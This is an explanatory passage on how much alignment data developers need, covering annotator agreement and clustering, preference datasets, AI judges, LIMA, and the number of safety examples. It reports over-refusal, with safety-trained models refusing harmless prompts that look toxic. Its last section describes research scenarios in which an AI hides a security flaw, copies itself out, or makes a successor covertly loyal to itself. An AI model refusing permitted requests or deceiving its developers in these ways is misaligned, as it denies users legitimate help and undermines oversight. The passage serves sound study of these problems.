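Shared errors distort the formula's estimate more seriously. Two annotators who are each wrong 25 per cent of the time agree on 62.5 per cent of pairs if their errors are independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they agree on 81 per cent, and the estimated usable share rises from 0.25 to 0.63 although neither annotator has become more accurate. A developer who sees agreement rise therefore needs independent evidence of accuracy. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who judged helpfulness and safety separately agreed on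 69.0 and 66.5 per cent of pairs, compared with 61.7 per cent for one combined verdict. The usable shares are 0.38, 0.33 and 0.23. The crowdworkers also agreed more often with the researchers when the questions were separate, which suggests that separating them made the labels more accurate.

For training, labelling new pairs is usually better than collecting several labels for each pair. With an error rate of 24.5 per cent, a majority vote of three annotators is wrong 15 per cent of the time, so three labels on one pair are worth 0.49 of a clean label, while one label on each of three pairs is worth a total of 0.78. The developer still needs some repeated labels to measure agreement.

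### A limit set by the number of people

Kish's clustering formula applies to annotators if we treat each person as a cluster. Labels from k people are then worth at most k/ρ independent verdicts, however many labels each person gives. With 100,000 comparisons from 40 annotators, each person gives 2,500. If ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 126 and the effective sample size is 794, just below the limit of 40/0.05 = 800. The first 50,000 comparisons were already worth 788, so the other 50,000 added only six. The unit here is one verdict from one randomly chosen person, who may make mistakes, whereas the 2a − 1 formula counts error-free labels.

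A limit of 800 independent verdicts can be too low to detect a preference when opinion is closely divided. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives the number needed as 2.63/δ², where δ is the preference's distance from an even split. This allows a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 10 per cent chance of missing a real preference. A 55 to 45 split (δ = 0.05) needs 1,052 independent verdicts, which the 40 annotators cannot supply however many labels they give. A hundred annotators could supply the equivalent by giving 22 labels each, or 2,200 in total.

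The limit applies to questions on which people's values differ. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people prefer an answer that affirms the user's faith, and others prefer a secular one. An annotator who favours religious answers will favour them in hundreds of conversations, so after a few dozen labels the developer learns little more about that person.

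This limit does not apply to checkable facts. When annotators judge whether a piece of code runs, for example, every label concerns a new fact, so 40 careful people can supply close to 100,000 useful labels. The relevant correction is then 2a − 1. This holds only if the annotators check. Bai and colleagues did not expect their crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and noticed that they often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. Collecting more labels, or adding annotators with the same habit, would not correct this.

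The ρ of 0.05 is an assumption borrowed from household surveys. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write that nobody has directly measured the correlation among annotators of preference data. They apply Kish's formula one level higher, to groups of annotators who share an employer and working conditions. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and each person gives one label, an assumed ρ of 0.1 makes them equivalent to about 48 independent annotators.

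InstructGPT offers indirect evidence on how much annotators' individual tastes matter. Ouyang and colleagues divided their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on the labels from four groups and tested each model on the fifth. The models predicted the excluded group's preferences with 69.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 72.4 per cent for annotators whose labels were in the training data. Individual tastes therefore made only a small difference among these contractors, who had passed the same screening test and mostly judged ordinary requests. The experiment does not measure the effect of tastes that all the contractors shared but other people do not.

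### The annotator pools

OpenAI hired annotators for InstructGPT through the freelancing platform Upwork and the data company Scale AI. It selected people who were good at spotting harmful answers and sensitive to the preferences of different groups. Anthropic used Upwork and Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and judged workers by the quality of their conversations instead of their labels. At one point, roughly 20 people had produced about 80 per cent of Anthropic's data.

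The limit is lower still when a few annotators give most of the labels. Zhang and colleagues count 115 annotators in Anthropic's public dataset. Suppose 20 of them gave 80 per cent of the labels, split equally, and the other 95 gave the rest. Using each person's share of the labels as a weight, Kish's formula for unequal weights gives the equivalent of 31 equally active annotators. With ρ = 0.05, the limit is then about 620 verdicts. This is a rough guide, because the shares may have changed during the project.

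Later datasets draw on far more people. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) introduced PRISM, which has 1,500 participants born in 75 countries. It includes samples matched to the British and American census by age, ethnicity and gender. Community Alignment, by Zhang and colleagues, has 3,603 annotators from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and two thirds of its comparisons are in languages other than English. The last column of the table assumes ρ = 0.05 and equally active annotators.

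| Dataset | Annotators | Comparisons | Comparisons per person | Worth in independent verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | 115 | 169,352 | 1,473 | 2,270 |
| PRISM, 2024 | 1,500 | 27,172 | 18 | 14,600 |
| Community Alignment, 2025 | 3,603 | 233,319 | 65 | 55,700 |

On these assumptions, PRISM has six times the effective sample size of Anthropic's dataset for questions about values, with less than a sixth of the comparisons. But a larger pool of annotators is not necessarily representative. Kirk and colleagues note that their participants were still disproportionately white, Western and educated, and that all of them spoke English. The design effect does not measure this kind of bias.

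Kirk and colleagues also tested how well a small panel can choose a language model for a whole population. They drew panels of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the American sample, selected the model each panel rated highest on average, and measured how well it suited the others in the sample. Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that suited the population badly. Panels of 100 men did worse for the whole sample than mixed panels of 100. Panels of 100 white participants appeared to do at least as well as mixed panels for the population as a whole, but worse for non-white participants. As in the two-region survey, the value of a sample depended on which group's average was being estimated.

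Even annotators from a large and representative pool can only judge the answers they see. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their choices with the answers of 21 language models. Respondents' values varied widely, but the models' answers were nearly all secular and focused on self-expression. When a model wrote four answers to a prompt independently, on average only 15 per cent of the sets contained one that leaned towards traditional values. An annotator with traditional values could not express them in the other 85 per cent, so of 100,000 labels collected on such sets, at most about 15,000 could provide any information about that preference.

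Zhang and colleagues raised the share from 15 to 60 per cent by asking one model for four answers that represent diverse values. They then used the prompts from PRISM to fine-tune models to favour particular values. Models trained on the deliberately varied answers won roughly 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons against the originals, while those trained on independently written answers did little better than chance. An AI judge supplied the labels and scored the results, so the experiment isolates the effect of the candidate answers but does not test how well the method captures real people's preferences.

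### Noisy and curated preference data

The largest public test of quality against quantity in preference data is *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company Skywork AI. The team collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. People verified a small set of pairs, and AI judges then labelled more, given similar human-verified pairs as examples. In the last stage, the team used reward models trained on these labels to choose which of the remaining pairs to keep and which to send back to the AI judges. The best reward model trained on the resulting data, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed all existing open reward models on seven benchmarks.

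In an experiment with an early version of the dataset, which had 16 million pairs, training on 12 million additional uncurated pairs produced no improvement over the model trained on the small starting set. Random noise cannot explain this, because even at 63 per cent agreement, 12 million labels would be worth about 3 million clean ones, and the starting set came from a collection of only about 80,000 pairs. The uncurated pairs must have contained systematic errors, or little that was new and relevant to the benchmarks. By contrast, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 290,000 curated pairs beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. The two models differed in more than their data, so this comparison does not measure how many uncurated pairs a curated pair is worth.

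Adding the discarded pairs with their verdicts reversed raised the best model's average score from 85.8 to 88.6. This fits the noise formula, in which (1 − 2η)² is the same for η = 0.9 as for η = 0.1. If the developer knows which kind a label is, one that is wrong nine times out of ten is as informative as one that is right nine times out of ten.

Liu and colleagues also tested separate parts of the first round of curation. Filtering by AI judges alone raised the score by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. Showing the AI judges human-verified examples added 0.9. A further experiment varied how the people worked:

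| Curation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Starting set only | 71.0 |
| People see only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| People also get a description of the task and guidelines for judging it | 72.1 |
| People also use search engines, AI assistants and other tools | 74.2 |

Each condition used a different subset of pairs, and reward models trained on these subsets before curation differed by up to 0.6 points, so the first gain of 0.4 could be chance. Most of the benefit came from giving people a way to check the answers, which suggests that much of the removable error was about facts. Liu and colleagues also cite concurrent work in which more data improved predictions of objective preferences but not of subjective ones.

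### AI judges as a single annotator

Developers increasingly let language models compare answers. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, reviews the biases that researchers have found in these judges. The judges favour the first answer, the longer answer, and answers from their own model family. Developers can reduce these biases by reversing the order of the answers, adjusting for length, and using a judge from a different family.

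It is safest to count an AI judge as one annotator for errors that nobody has identified. With k = 1 and ρ = 0.05, its 100,000 verdicts on a question of values are equivalent to at most 20 independent ones. Even 20 is too high, because the formula assumes an annotator drawn at random from the population, which an AI judge is not. Adding judges helps little if they make the same mistakes. If the errors of five judges have a correlation of 0.6, the same clustering formula makes them equivalent to 1.5 independent judges.

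An AI judge can be more accurate than a single crowdworker. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 people rated 900 answers from AI assistants, with about five people rating each answer. Agreement between OpenAI's o3 and the average human score was 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between one person and the average of the others was only 0.32. But averaging over more people removes more of their random errors, while asking o3 again mostly repeats its errors.

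Selecting training data with a single automatic judge can go wrong. In a common recipe, a language model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the developer trains the language model on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers as a pair. When Xiao and colleagues increased the number of answers per prompt from 5 to 200, the trained models did not improve consistently, and some got worse. Results were best when the rejected answer scored about two standard deviations below the average, instead of being the lowest-scoring one. For one model, this added about 3 percentage points to its win rate. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the most extreme pairs cause overfitting. The reward model's mistakes at the extremes may also contribute, but they cannot be the whole explanation, because choosing higher-scoring preferred answers generally kept helping.

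Comparing two reward models does not reveal the errors they share. Bai and colleagues split their dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a language model to maximize the scores from one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, that reward model's scores rose above the other's, which exposed errors specific to one half. Any bias the crowdworkers shared would have been in both halves.

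A small number of human labels can correct the average of many AI verdicts. Suppose an AI judge compares 100,000 pairs, each with a long and a short answer, and prefers the long one in 60 per cent. A thousand randomly chosen people each judge one pair from a random subset. On this subset the judge prefers the long answer in 61 per cent of pairs and the people in 52 per cent. The judge is therefore about 9 points too high, and the corrected estimate is 51 per cent. Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator. For n human verdicts and N AI verdicts, its variance is approximately

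variance(human verdict − AI verdict) / n + variance(AI verdict) / N

If the people and the judge disagree on 20 per cent of the pairs, the combined labels are worth about 1,300 human verdicts. If they disagree on only 10 per cent, close to the 9 per cent minimum set by the gap between 61 and 52, the combined labels are worth about 2,600. The human labels remove the judge's bias in either case, but the AI verdicts add much precision only when the judge is already good. If the 1,000 human verdicts came from 40 people instead, the clustering formula would apply to them again.

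A developer can correct a training loss in the same way, by computing the average loss on the AI labels and then adding a correction. The correction is the loss on the human label minus the loss on the AI label, averaged over the pairs that have both. Skywork's method is less formal. It puts human-verified examples in the judges' instructions, which is not guaranteed to remove a bias.

### Disagreement as information

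The 2a − 1 formula counts every disagreement as a mistake. Yet two people who never make mistakes also agree 63 per cent of the time if 24.5 per cent of the population prefers the other answer. The formula gives 0.26 whether the disagreement comes from mistakes or from different preferences, although in the second case every label correctly records what someone wants. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite several studies that treat such variation as a signal, including one in which models that kept individual annotators' perspectives outperformed majority votes on subjective tasks.

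PRISM contains direct evidence that people want different things. Participants disagreed about answers even when they asked the same question, such as whether God exists. Kirk and colleagues found that, in the American sample, the most popular of 21 models was a participant's first choice only 45 per cent of the time, even though each participant chose among at most four.

Reward models can record such a split, but the training that follows largely erases it. If 75 per cent of people prefer answer A to answer B, a well-fitted reward model scores A ln 3 higher than B. With λ = 0.1, the ideal language model then multiplies the odds of A by 3^10, or about 59,000. The quarter of people who prefer B will almost never get it, even with cleaner labels.

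Some disagreement is noise, and developers can estimate how much by asking the same person twice. Let s be the rate at which people agree with their own earlier verdicts. If slips are independent and nobody remembers their earlier answer, 2s − 1 is the usable share after slips alone, and dividing 2a − 1 by 2s − 1 gives the part due to real differences between people. With a = 0.63 and s = 0.9, this is 0.26/0.8 = 0.325, which means that people slip about 5 per cent of the time and about 21 per cent of them hold a real minority preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) similarly uses annotators' inconsistency to test whether their labels reflect real preferences, and reports that inconsistency varies between subjects. However, an annotator can be consistent without having a considered preference, for example by always favouring longer answers without reading them.

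Another reply is to model each annotator separately. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a common way to do this, which multiplies the difference in scores by a number for each annotator. The number is large for annotators whose choices closely follow the shared ranking and small for those who choose almost at random. This works well when annotators differ in attention or expertise, but badly when they differ in values, because a careful annotator from a minority will also depart from the shared ranking and may receive a small number.

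Developers often have to decide whether to keep annotators who give many unexpected answers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists this among the choices that developers make very differently, often with little justification in their technical reports. Before removing such annotators, a developer should check whether they contradict themselves or only disagree with the majority.

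## Fine-tuning on a thousand curated examples

The alignment researcher Jacob Hilton has asked how much alignment data developers will need in the long run. If they need a lot, they will have to delegate the work, check its quality, and guard against people who insert errors on purpose. If a small amount is enough, a few experts can examine every example, and developers could even consult the public about individual ones.

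Hilton gave arguments on both sides. Larger pretrained models learn a task from fewer examples. Developers might accept rough data in early rounds of fine-tuning and be strict only in the last few. Once a model is capable enough to understand what it means to do as people intend, the instruction to do so contains very little information. On the other side, reinforcement learning from scratch takes tens or hundreds of millions of trials to master simple video games. Scaling laws such as Chinchilla's have a separate term for data, so even an infinitely large model trained from scratch would need a lot of data. Some ways of saving data involve telling the model exactly how people will evaluate it, which could make the evaluation easier to exploit. As models take on harder and more specialised work, there is also more to specify about how they should behave.

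Commenters objected that data does not determine how a model generalises. Many different models can fit the same examples equally well, and only some of them will behave well in other situations. Hilton treated this as a separate problem from whether the examples favour the right behaviour. The two problems can't be separated when estimating an exchange rate between datasets, because two datasets that lead to the same test score may lead to different behaviour outside the test. Anyone who claims that a given number of examples is enough therefore has to name the test.

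### LIMA

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known argument that a small number of examples can be enough. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens in total. They took 400 examples from the question-and-answer sites of Stack Exchange, 200 from the instruction site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from a collection of standard language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. They wanted varied prompts but answers in one consistent style. From Stack Exchange, for instance, they took only highly rated answers of moderate length and dropped any written in the first person.

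Crowdworkers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with answers that Zhou and colleagues had collected from other systems in April 2023. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4, 58 per cent with Google's Bard and 65 per cent with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. These figures include ties, so people preferred GPT-4 in 57 per cent of cases. A more useful comparison is with the same base model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 machine-written examples. People tended to prefer LIMA's answers to that model's.

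To find out why, Zhou and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on different data and had ChatGPT grade their answers from 1 to 6.

- **Quality:** 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples gave a score about 0.5 points higher than 2,000 unfiltered ones.
- **Diversity:** Stack Exchange did better than wikiHow, where every prompt is a "how to" question, though the two sources also differ in other ways.
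- **Quantity:** Up to 16 times as many filtered examples brought no improvement.

The last result makes it hard to say how many unfiltered examples equal one filtered example. If the score for unfiltered examples also levels off, but at a lower value, no number of them would match the filtered set. Zhou and colleagues did not vary the amount of unfiltered data, so we can't tell whether it does.

Adding a small amount of a missing kind of data had a large effect. None of the 1,000 examples was a conversation with several turns, and the model failed in 15 of 42 turns across ten test conversations. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues and retrained the model, it failed in 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent turns rose from 45 to 76 per cent.

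Zhou and colleagues assembled the 1,000 examples to test what they call the "superficial alignment hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment only teaches it which format to use with people. The researchers took the results as strong support for the hypothesis.

During training, the loss on held-out Stack Exchange answers rose while the quality of the model's own answers improved. Zhou and colleagues trained for 15 epochs and picked the best version from between the 5th and 10th epochs by reading answers to 50 prompts. A developer who judged the effect of repetition by loss alone, as the studies of repeated web text did, would have stopped too early.

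### How pretraining multiplies a small dataset

Two years before LIMA, *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) measured how much data pretraining saves, using a model pretrained on English text and fine-tuned on Python code.

1. Fine-tune the pretrained model on D_F characters of Python and note its loss on new Python code.
2. Train models of the same size from scratch on different amounts of Python, and find the amount that gives the same loss.
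3. Subtract D_F. The remainder, D_T, is the effective data transferred, or the amount of Python that pretraining replaced.

The reference unit is a character of Python read by a model that has seen nothing else. For small fine-tuning sets the results followed a power law,

D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

where N is the number of parameters. For pretraining on text, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38. Since D_T is much larger than D_F, pretraining multiplies the fine-tuning set by about

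D_T / D_F = k × N^β / D_F^(1 − α)

With 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, N^β is 774 and D_F^α is 9.7, so D_T is about 142 million characters and the multiplier is about 475. The paper's own illustration gives a multiplier of roughly 1,000 for this case, so the formula is accurate only to within a factor of about two. When half the pretraining data was code in other languages, k was 210,000 and α was 0.096, which gives a multiplier of about 1,800. Pretraining helps more when its data is closer to the target, which is one reason to include documents about well-behaved AI in pretraining, as *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) does.

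The law may also explain why LIMA's curve was so flat. Ten times as much Python for fine-tuning raises D_T by a factor of 10^0.18, or 1.5, so the total effective data grows from about 143 million characters to 219 million. Suppose the avoidable loss falls as the effective data to the power 0.3. Ten times the data would then halve the avoidable loss of a model trained from scratch, but lower that of the pretrained model by only 12 per cent. Making the model ten times as large raises D_T by a factor of 2.4, an increase that would otherwise take over a hundred times as much Python. This supports Hilton's point that larger models need fewer examples.

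Hernandez and colleagues tested only next-token prediction, and only on Python. The law holds when D_F is at most a tenth of the data needed to come within 1 per cent of the best possible loss. With much more data than that, their smallest pretrained models did worse than models of the same size trained from scratch. The second step is also impossible for alignment data, because a model trained only on a few thousand polite refusals could not write a sentence. The law can explain why a small set has a large effect, but we can't use it to calculate LIMA's multiplier.

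### Style and ability

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) repeated the experiment with tests that have right answers. They fine-tuned several model families on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, programming, instruction following or multi-step reasoning. The models learned the answer format from about 100 examples, but their accuracy kept rising roughly as a power of the number of examples. Most remaining mistakes were reasoning errors.

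They also compared two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model, one fine-tuned on the LIMA examples and the other on 1,000 examples of the target task.

| Test | Accuracy with LIMA | Accuracy with task examples | AI judge prefers LIMA | AI judge prefers task examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.2% |
| Multi-step questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

On mathematics, the judge, GPT-4o, overwhelmingly preferred the model that was usually wrong, although its preference agreed with accuracy on the multi-step questions. LIMA also measured which answers people and GPT-4 preferred, and it used grades from ChatGPT to test the effect of quantity. LIMA's results are good evidence that a thousand examples can teach a pleasing style, but much weaker evidence about anything else.

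Much of the argument that followed was about what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced the word with a measurement, the length of the shortest program that reaches a certain score on a task when given a pretrained model. The program may contain a prompt, a set of training examples or a small set of additional parameters. The model compresses any text in the program, so a token to which it gives probability p takes up −log₂ p bits. Predictable text therefore takes up very few bits, while a token with a probability of one in a thousand takes up about 10.

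By this measure, adaptation takes very little information. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, brought the pretrained 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2 per cent on the same school mathematics test. None of the three pretrained models in the study had scored above 30 per cent before adaptation. A program of about 150 kilobytes reached 78.4 per cent. For comparison, if LIMA's text compressed to as many bits per token under its model as web text does under Chinchilla, the 1,000 examples would take up about 270 kilobytes.

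Critics had pointed out that a few examples do not bring a model to its best performance. Vergara-Browne and colleagues agree, but they make the target score part of the definition, so a short program may be enough to do a task fairly well even if doing it as well as possible takes a long one. The 32-billion-parameter model barely improved on 78.4 per cent even with their largest programs. In 2025, Chen and colleagues trained only a model's output layer, found that this was not enough for reasoning tasks, and concluded that reasoning is not superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that adjusting that layer is an inefficient way to adapt the model, since it required more bits than other methods and gave lower accuracy. The question is not entirely settled, as *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) also accepts that much of what alignment changes is a small set of stylistic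 tokens, but argues that reasoning ability may be less superficial.

These measurements support Hilton's argument that a capable model needs little information, but they don't show that a developer needs little data, because the program's length doesn't account for the search that found it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried many prompts, subsets and settings, and needed test questions with known answers to identify the best. None of the tasks was about safe behaviour, for which such answers are harder to write.

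*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) makes a better distinction than the one between style and ability. Later training can make behaviour that the model could already produce more likely, or it can add behaviour that was out of reach. Small sets should be enough to make existing behaviour more likely. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) may be an example. Training on 363 office tasks, none of which involved software, improved a 122-billion-parameter model's results on a software-engineering test. The researchers saw the model set goals, keep to them and check its work more often, but they have not yet established that this caused the improvement. Each task was also a long piece of work with several tools, so the 363 tasks contain far more training signal than 363 short answers.

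### Dividing a budget

A developer with money for a fixed number of examples can spend it on demonstrations (prompts with a desired answer) or on preference pairs. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) compared these options in over 1,000 training runs with budgets from 100 to 20,000 examples. The runs used models of up to 8 billion parameters and covered summarization, helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics.

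Below 1,000 examples, using the whole budget for demonstrations worked best. With larger budgets, the best share of preference pairs grew, often to three quarters. Using only preference pairs worked badly, especially in mathematics, because the untuned model often answered without showing any steps and preference training did little to change that. Using the first tenth of the budget for demonstrations raised results on mathematics tests by 15 to 20 per cent.

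On three of the tasks, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations and the rest preference pairs, did as well as 20,000 examples with three quarters demonstrations. The larger set contained more of both kinds, with 15,000 demonstrations against 1,250 and 5,000 pairs against 3,750, so something other than quantity must have limited its results. Perhaps long training on demonstrations leaves the preference stage less room to improve the model. Whatever the reason, a demonstration isn't worth a fixed number of pairs, because the value of each depends on how much of the other the model has already seen.

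For preference data alone, Khera, Ghosh and Dutta (2024), in *Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models via Data Sampling*, fitted a curve that levels off:

R(x) = r − (r − a) × e^(−bx)

R is the share of comparisons the model wins after training on x per cent of a dataset, a is its starting value, r is the plateau and b is the speed of approach. Each additional per cent of the data removes the same fraction of the remaining gap between R and r. If the first 10 per cent closes nine tenths of the gap, the next 10 per cent closes nine tenths of what is left, and the remaining 80 per cent adds almost nothing.

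Khera and colleagues fitted this to three public datasets of 28,000 to 122,000 labelled answers, then picked small, varied subsets that did about as well as the full sets. From Anthropic's data, about 3,000 selected answers gave a win rate of 84.9 per cent, against 78.7 per cent for about 8,500 random ones, so each selected answer was worth at least 2.9 random answers.

The plateau need not contradict the power law for accuracy, because the two curves measure different things. Khera and colleagues had GPT-4o judge which answer was better, and scores from such comparisons can level off while accuracy still rises. They also evaluated checkpoints from a single pass through each dataset instead of training a separate model on each amount of data. The plateau is specific to one dataset and one way of training on it, and different data could raise it.

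### What two million examples buy

Developers use far more than a thousand examples. Ettinger and colleagues also made a version of Olmo 3 that answers without reasoning at length first. Its fine-tuning set has 2,152,112 examples, of which 110,295 (5 per cent) come from safety datasets. Its preference set has 259,922 pairs, of which 26,671 (10 per cent) are on safety. Other researchers use these sets as a standard recipe. *Alignment Pretraining* reuses the recipe with 2.1 million examples and 150,000 pairs, while *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) uses 1.94 million examples after dropping those with missing content.

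Most of this data has little to do with style. It includes 311,000 reasoning problems with checkable answers, 302,000 requests from real users, 228,000 examples of using software tools and 186,000 examples of writing Python. While choosing the mixture, Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned the previous Olmo model on 100,000 general examples and then added one type of data at a time. The average in the table covers eight tests, none of them about safety.

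| Data added | Average | Mathematics (MATH) | Instruction following (IFEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0 | 6.6 | 61.7 | 5.8 |
| Mathematics | 29.3 | 14.2 | 54.0 | 5.4 |
| Instruction following | 30.7 | 7.9 | 74.1 | 5.5 |
| Conversations | 30.9 | 6.9 | 59.7 | 19.2 |
| Safety | 27.0 | 6.5 | 56.0 | 6.8 |

Each type of data mainly improved scores on its own test and often lowered scores on others. In this sense, a large fine-tuning set is many smaller ones combined, and its total size is a poor guide to whether any one of them is large enough. The table shows only the downside of safety data, because none of its tests measures the benefit.

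Vergara-Browne and colleagues' program lengths also show what the large sets achieve. To get their best mathematics score from the pretrained 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, they needed a program of about 600 kilobytes, and for instruction following they needed about 3 megabytes. After Olmo's full later training, anything beyond about 1 kilobyte made little difference. The developer has already adapted the model, so users can get good results with a short prompt. However, part of the effect is explained by Olmo's training data, which included examples for both tests.

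Scores for chat and logic puzzles rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs and then levelled off or fell, while the score on competition mathematics was still rising. Ettinger and colleagues therefore treated the amount of preference data as a setting to tune. They also found that the contrast between the two answers in a pair mattered. When strong models wrote all the answers, using a better judge and newer models did not improve on the old preference data (an average of 55.4 compared with 55.5). Adding answers from weak models and always using the worst answer as the rejected one raised the average to 57.4.

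The later training stages did not improve safety. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the safety score went from 92.1 after fine-tuning to 88.9 after preference training and 89.5 after reinforcement learning, while the score on the MATH test rose from 74.4 to 86.6 and then 93.4.

### Enough safety examples, and too many

LIMA's training data contained 13 examples that refuse a harmful request in part or in full. The model answered 80 per cent of 30 sensitive test prompts safely, but only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. With only ten such prompts, the true rate of safe answers to them could be anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent.

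In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added different numbers of safety examples, from 100 to 2,000, to 20,000 ordinary ones from Alpaca. Adding a few hundred, about 3 per cent of the data, made the models substantially safer without a significant loss of general ability.

Two years later, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, used almost the same set-up with Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, to test which safety examples are most useful. They compared randomly drawn examples with a selected set consisting only of refusals of harmful requests, spread evenly over the types of harm. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. The last column gives the number of random examples that would match the selected ones, calculated by linear interpolation between the random results.

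| Safety examples | Random | Selected | Equivalent random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 46.9% | 66 |
| 100 | 38.7% | 31.4% | 132 |
| 150 | 27.4% | 20.4% | 204 |
| 250 | 14.4% | 11.9% | 315 |
| 350 | 10.5% | 9.8% | 409 |
| 500 | 8.7% | 7.8% | 788 |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.3% | beyond the range tested |

A selected example was worth between 1.2 and 1.6 random ones. The figures for 350 and 500 are the least reliable because the curve is nearly flat there, and the differences are smaller than the reported margins of error. Pham and colleagues' separate harmfulness score gives almost the same rate for 150 examples, 1.36 in both cases. Their abstract reports a 41 per cent reduction in harmfulness from 0.05 per cent additional data, but the results table shows that reduction with 100 examples, which is 0.5 per cent.

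The first 500 random examples brought the success rate of attacks below 9 per cent, and the next 500 lowered it by only 1.6 points. With all 1,000, one attack in fourteen still succeeded, which is far from rare.

Too many safety examples can also make a model refuse harmless questions. Bianchi and colleagues found this with questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill weeds, and Pham and colleagues saw the same. The problem has persisted since 2023. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), safety training enabled two newer models to resist over 90 per cent of attacks, but models trained this way also refused more than 20 per cent of harmless prompts that looked toxic.

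According to the same study, this happens because a training step that makes refusal more likely for one prompt also changes the answers to other prompts, in proportion to how similarly the model processes them. Small safety sets work because harmful requests resemble one another, so a few hundred examples of refusal can cover thousands of requests the model has never seen. But "How do I kill a process?" resembles "How do I kill a person?" in much the same way, so each additional example makes the model more likely to refuse both.

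The content of the examples can matter more than their number. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* traces needless refusals to the similarity between harmful prompts and harmless ones that look harmful, so the obvious remedy is to add such harmless prompts with helpful answers. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) did this with 248 examples built around the phrases that set off refusals. These reduced needless refusals far more than about 22,000 general examples from Alpaca did. According to *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), Olmo's preference pairs teach the model both to refuse dangerous requests and to answer safe questions that contain sensitive words.

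The wording of the refusal matters too. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained models on between 256 and 2,048 safety examples. At every size, models that learned only the reasons for declining refused fewer harmless requests than models that learned explicit refusals. Pham and colleagues, however, found that refusals of harmful requests were the most effective type of example for reducing harm. The type of example that most efficiently reduces harmful responses can therefore be a poor choice for reducing refusals of harmless requests, and vice versa, so a developer has to measure both errors.

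How many examples are enough depends on how often each kind of request occurs and how bad each mistake is. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations contain an attack and 1,000 contain a harmless request that looks harmful. By Pham and colleagues' figures, going from 500 to 1,000 randomly chosen safety examples would prevent 1.6 harmful answers. If it also raised the refusal rate on the harmless requests by one percentage point, it would cause 10 needless refusals. The extra 500 examples would then be worthwhile only if one harmful answer did more damage than about six needless refusals.

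## Adding documents about well-behaved AI to pretraining

Refusal examples show a model what to do when a user asks for something harmful, but not what to do when the model itself could cause harm, for instance by hiding a security flaw from its developers or copying itself to an outside server. Developers can't anticipate every such situation and write an example for it. But a pretrained model has already learned to predict what an AI would do in these situations, because its training text includes science fiction about rogue machines and research on how AI systems might deceive people. If these predictions shape how the model behaves once someone tells it that it is an AI assistant, developers could improve them by adding documents about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining data.

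### Four models and 4,174 questions

Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this idea in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The first was trained only on ordinary text. For the second, they used a keyword list to remove most text about AI, which was about 9 per cent of the pretraining data, and repeated other text to replace it. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of synthetic documents (5 billion tokens in pretraining and 500 million in midtraining). These documents described AI systems that misbehaved for one model and AI systems that behaved well for the other.

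The test consisted of 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it share its developers' goals, or make it loyal to the AI's own goals while appearing to comply. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from blog posts, podcast transcripts and other articles about AI safety, and 1,503 from a textbook. For each article question, other language models wrote thousands of documents in which an AI faces a similar choice, picks one option and explains why. The researchers generated no documents for the textbook questions, so these tested whether a model had learned anything beyond the scenarios it had read about.

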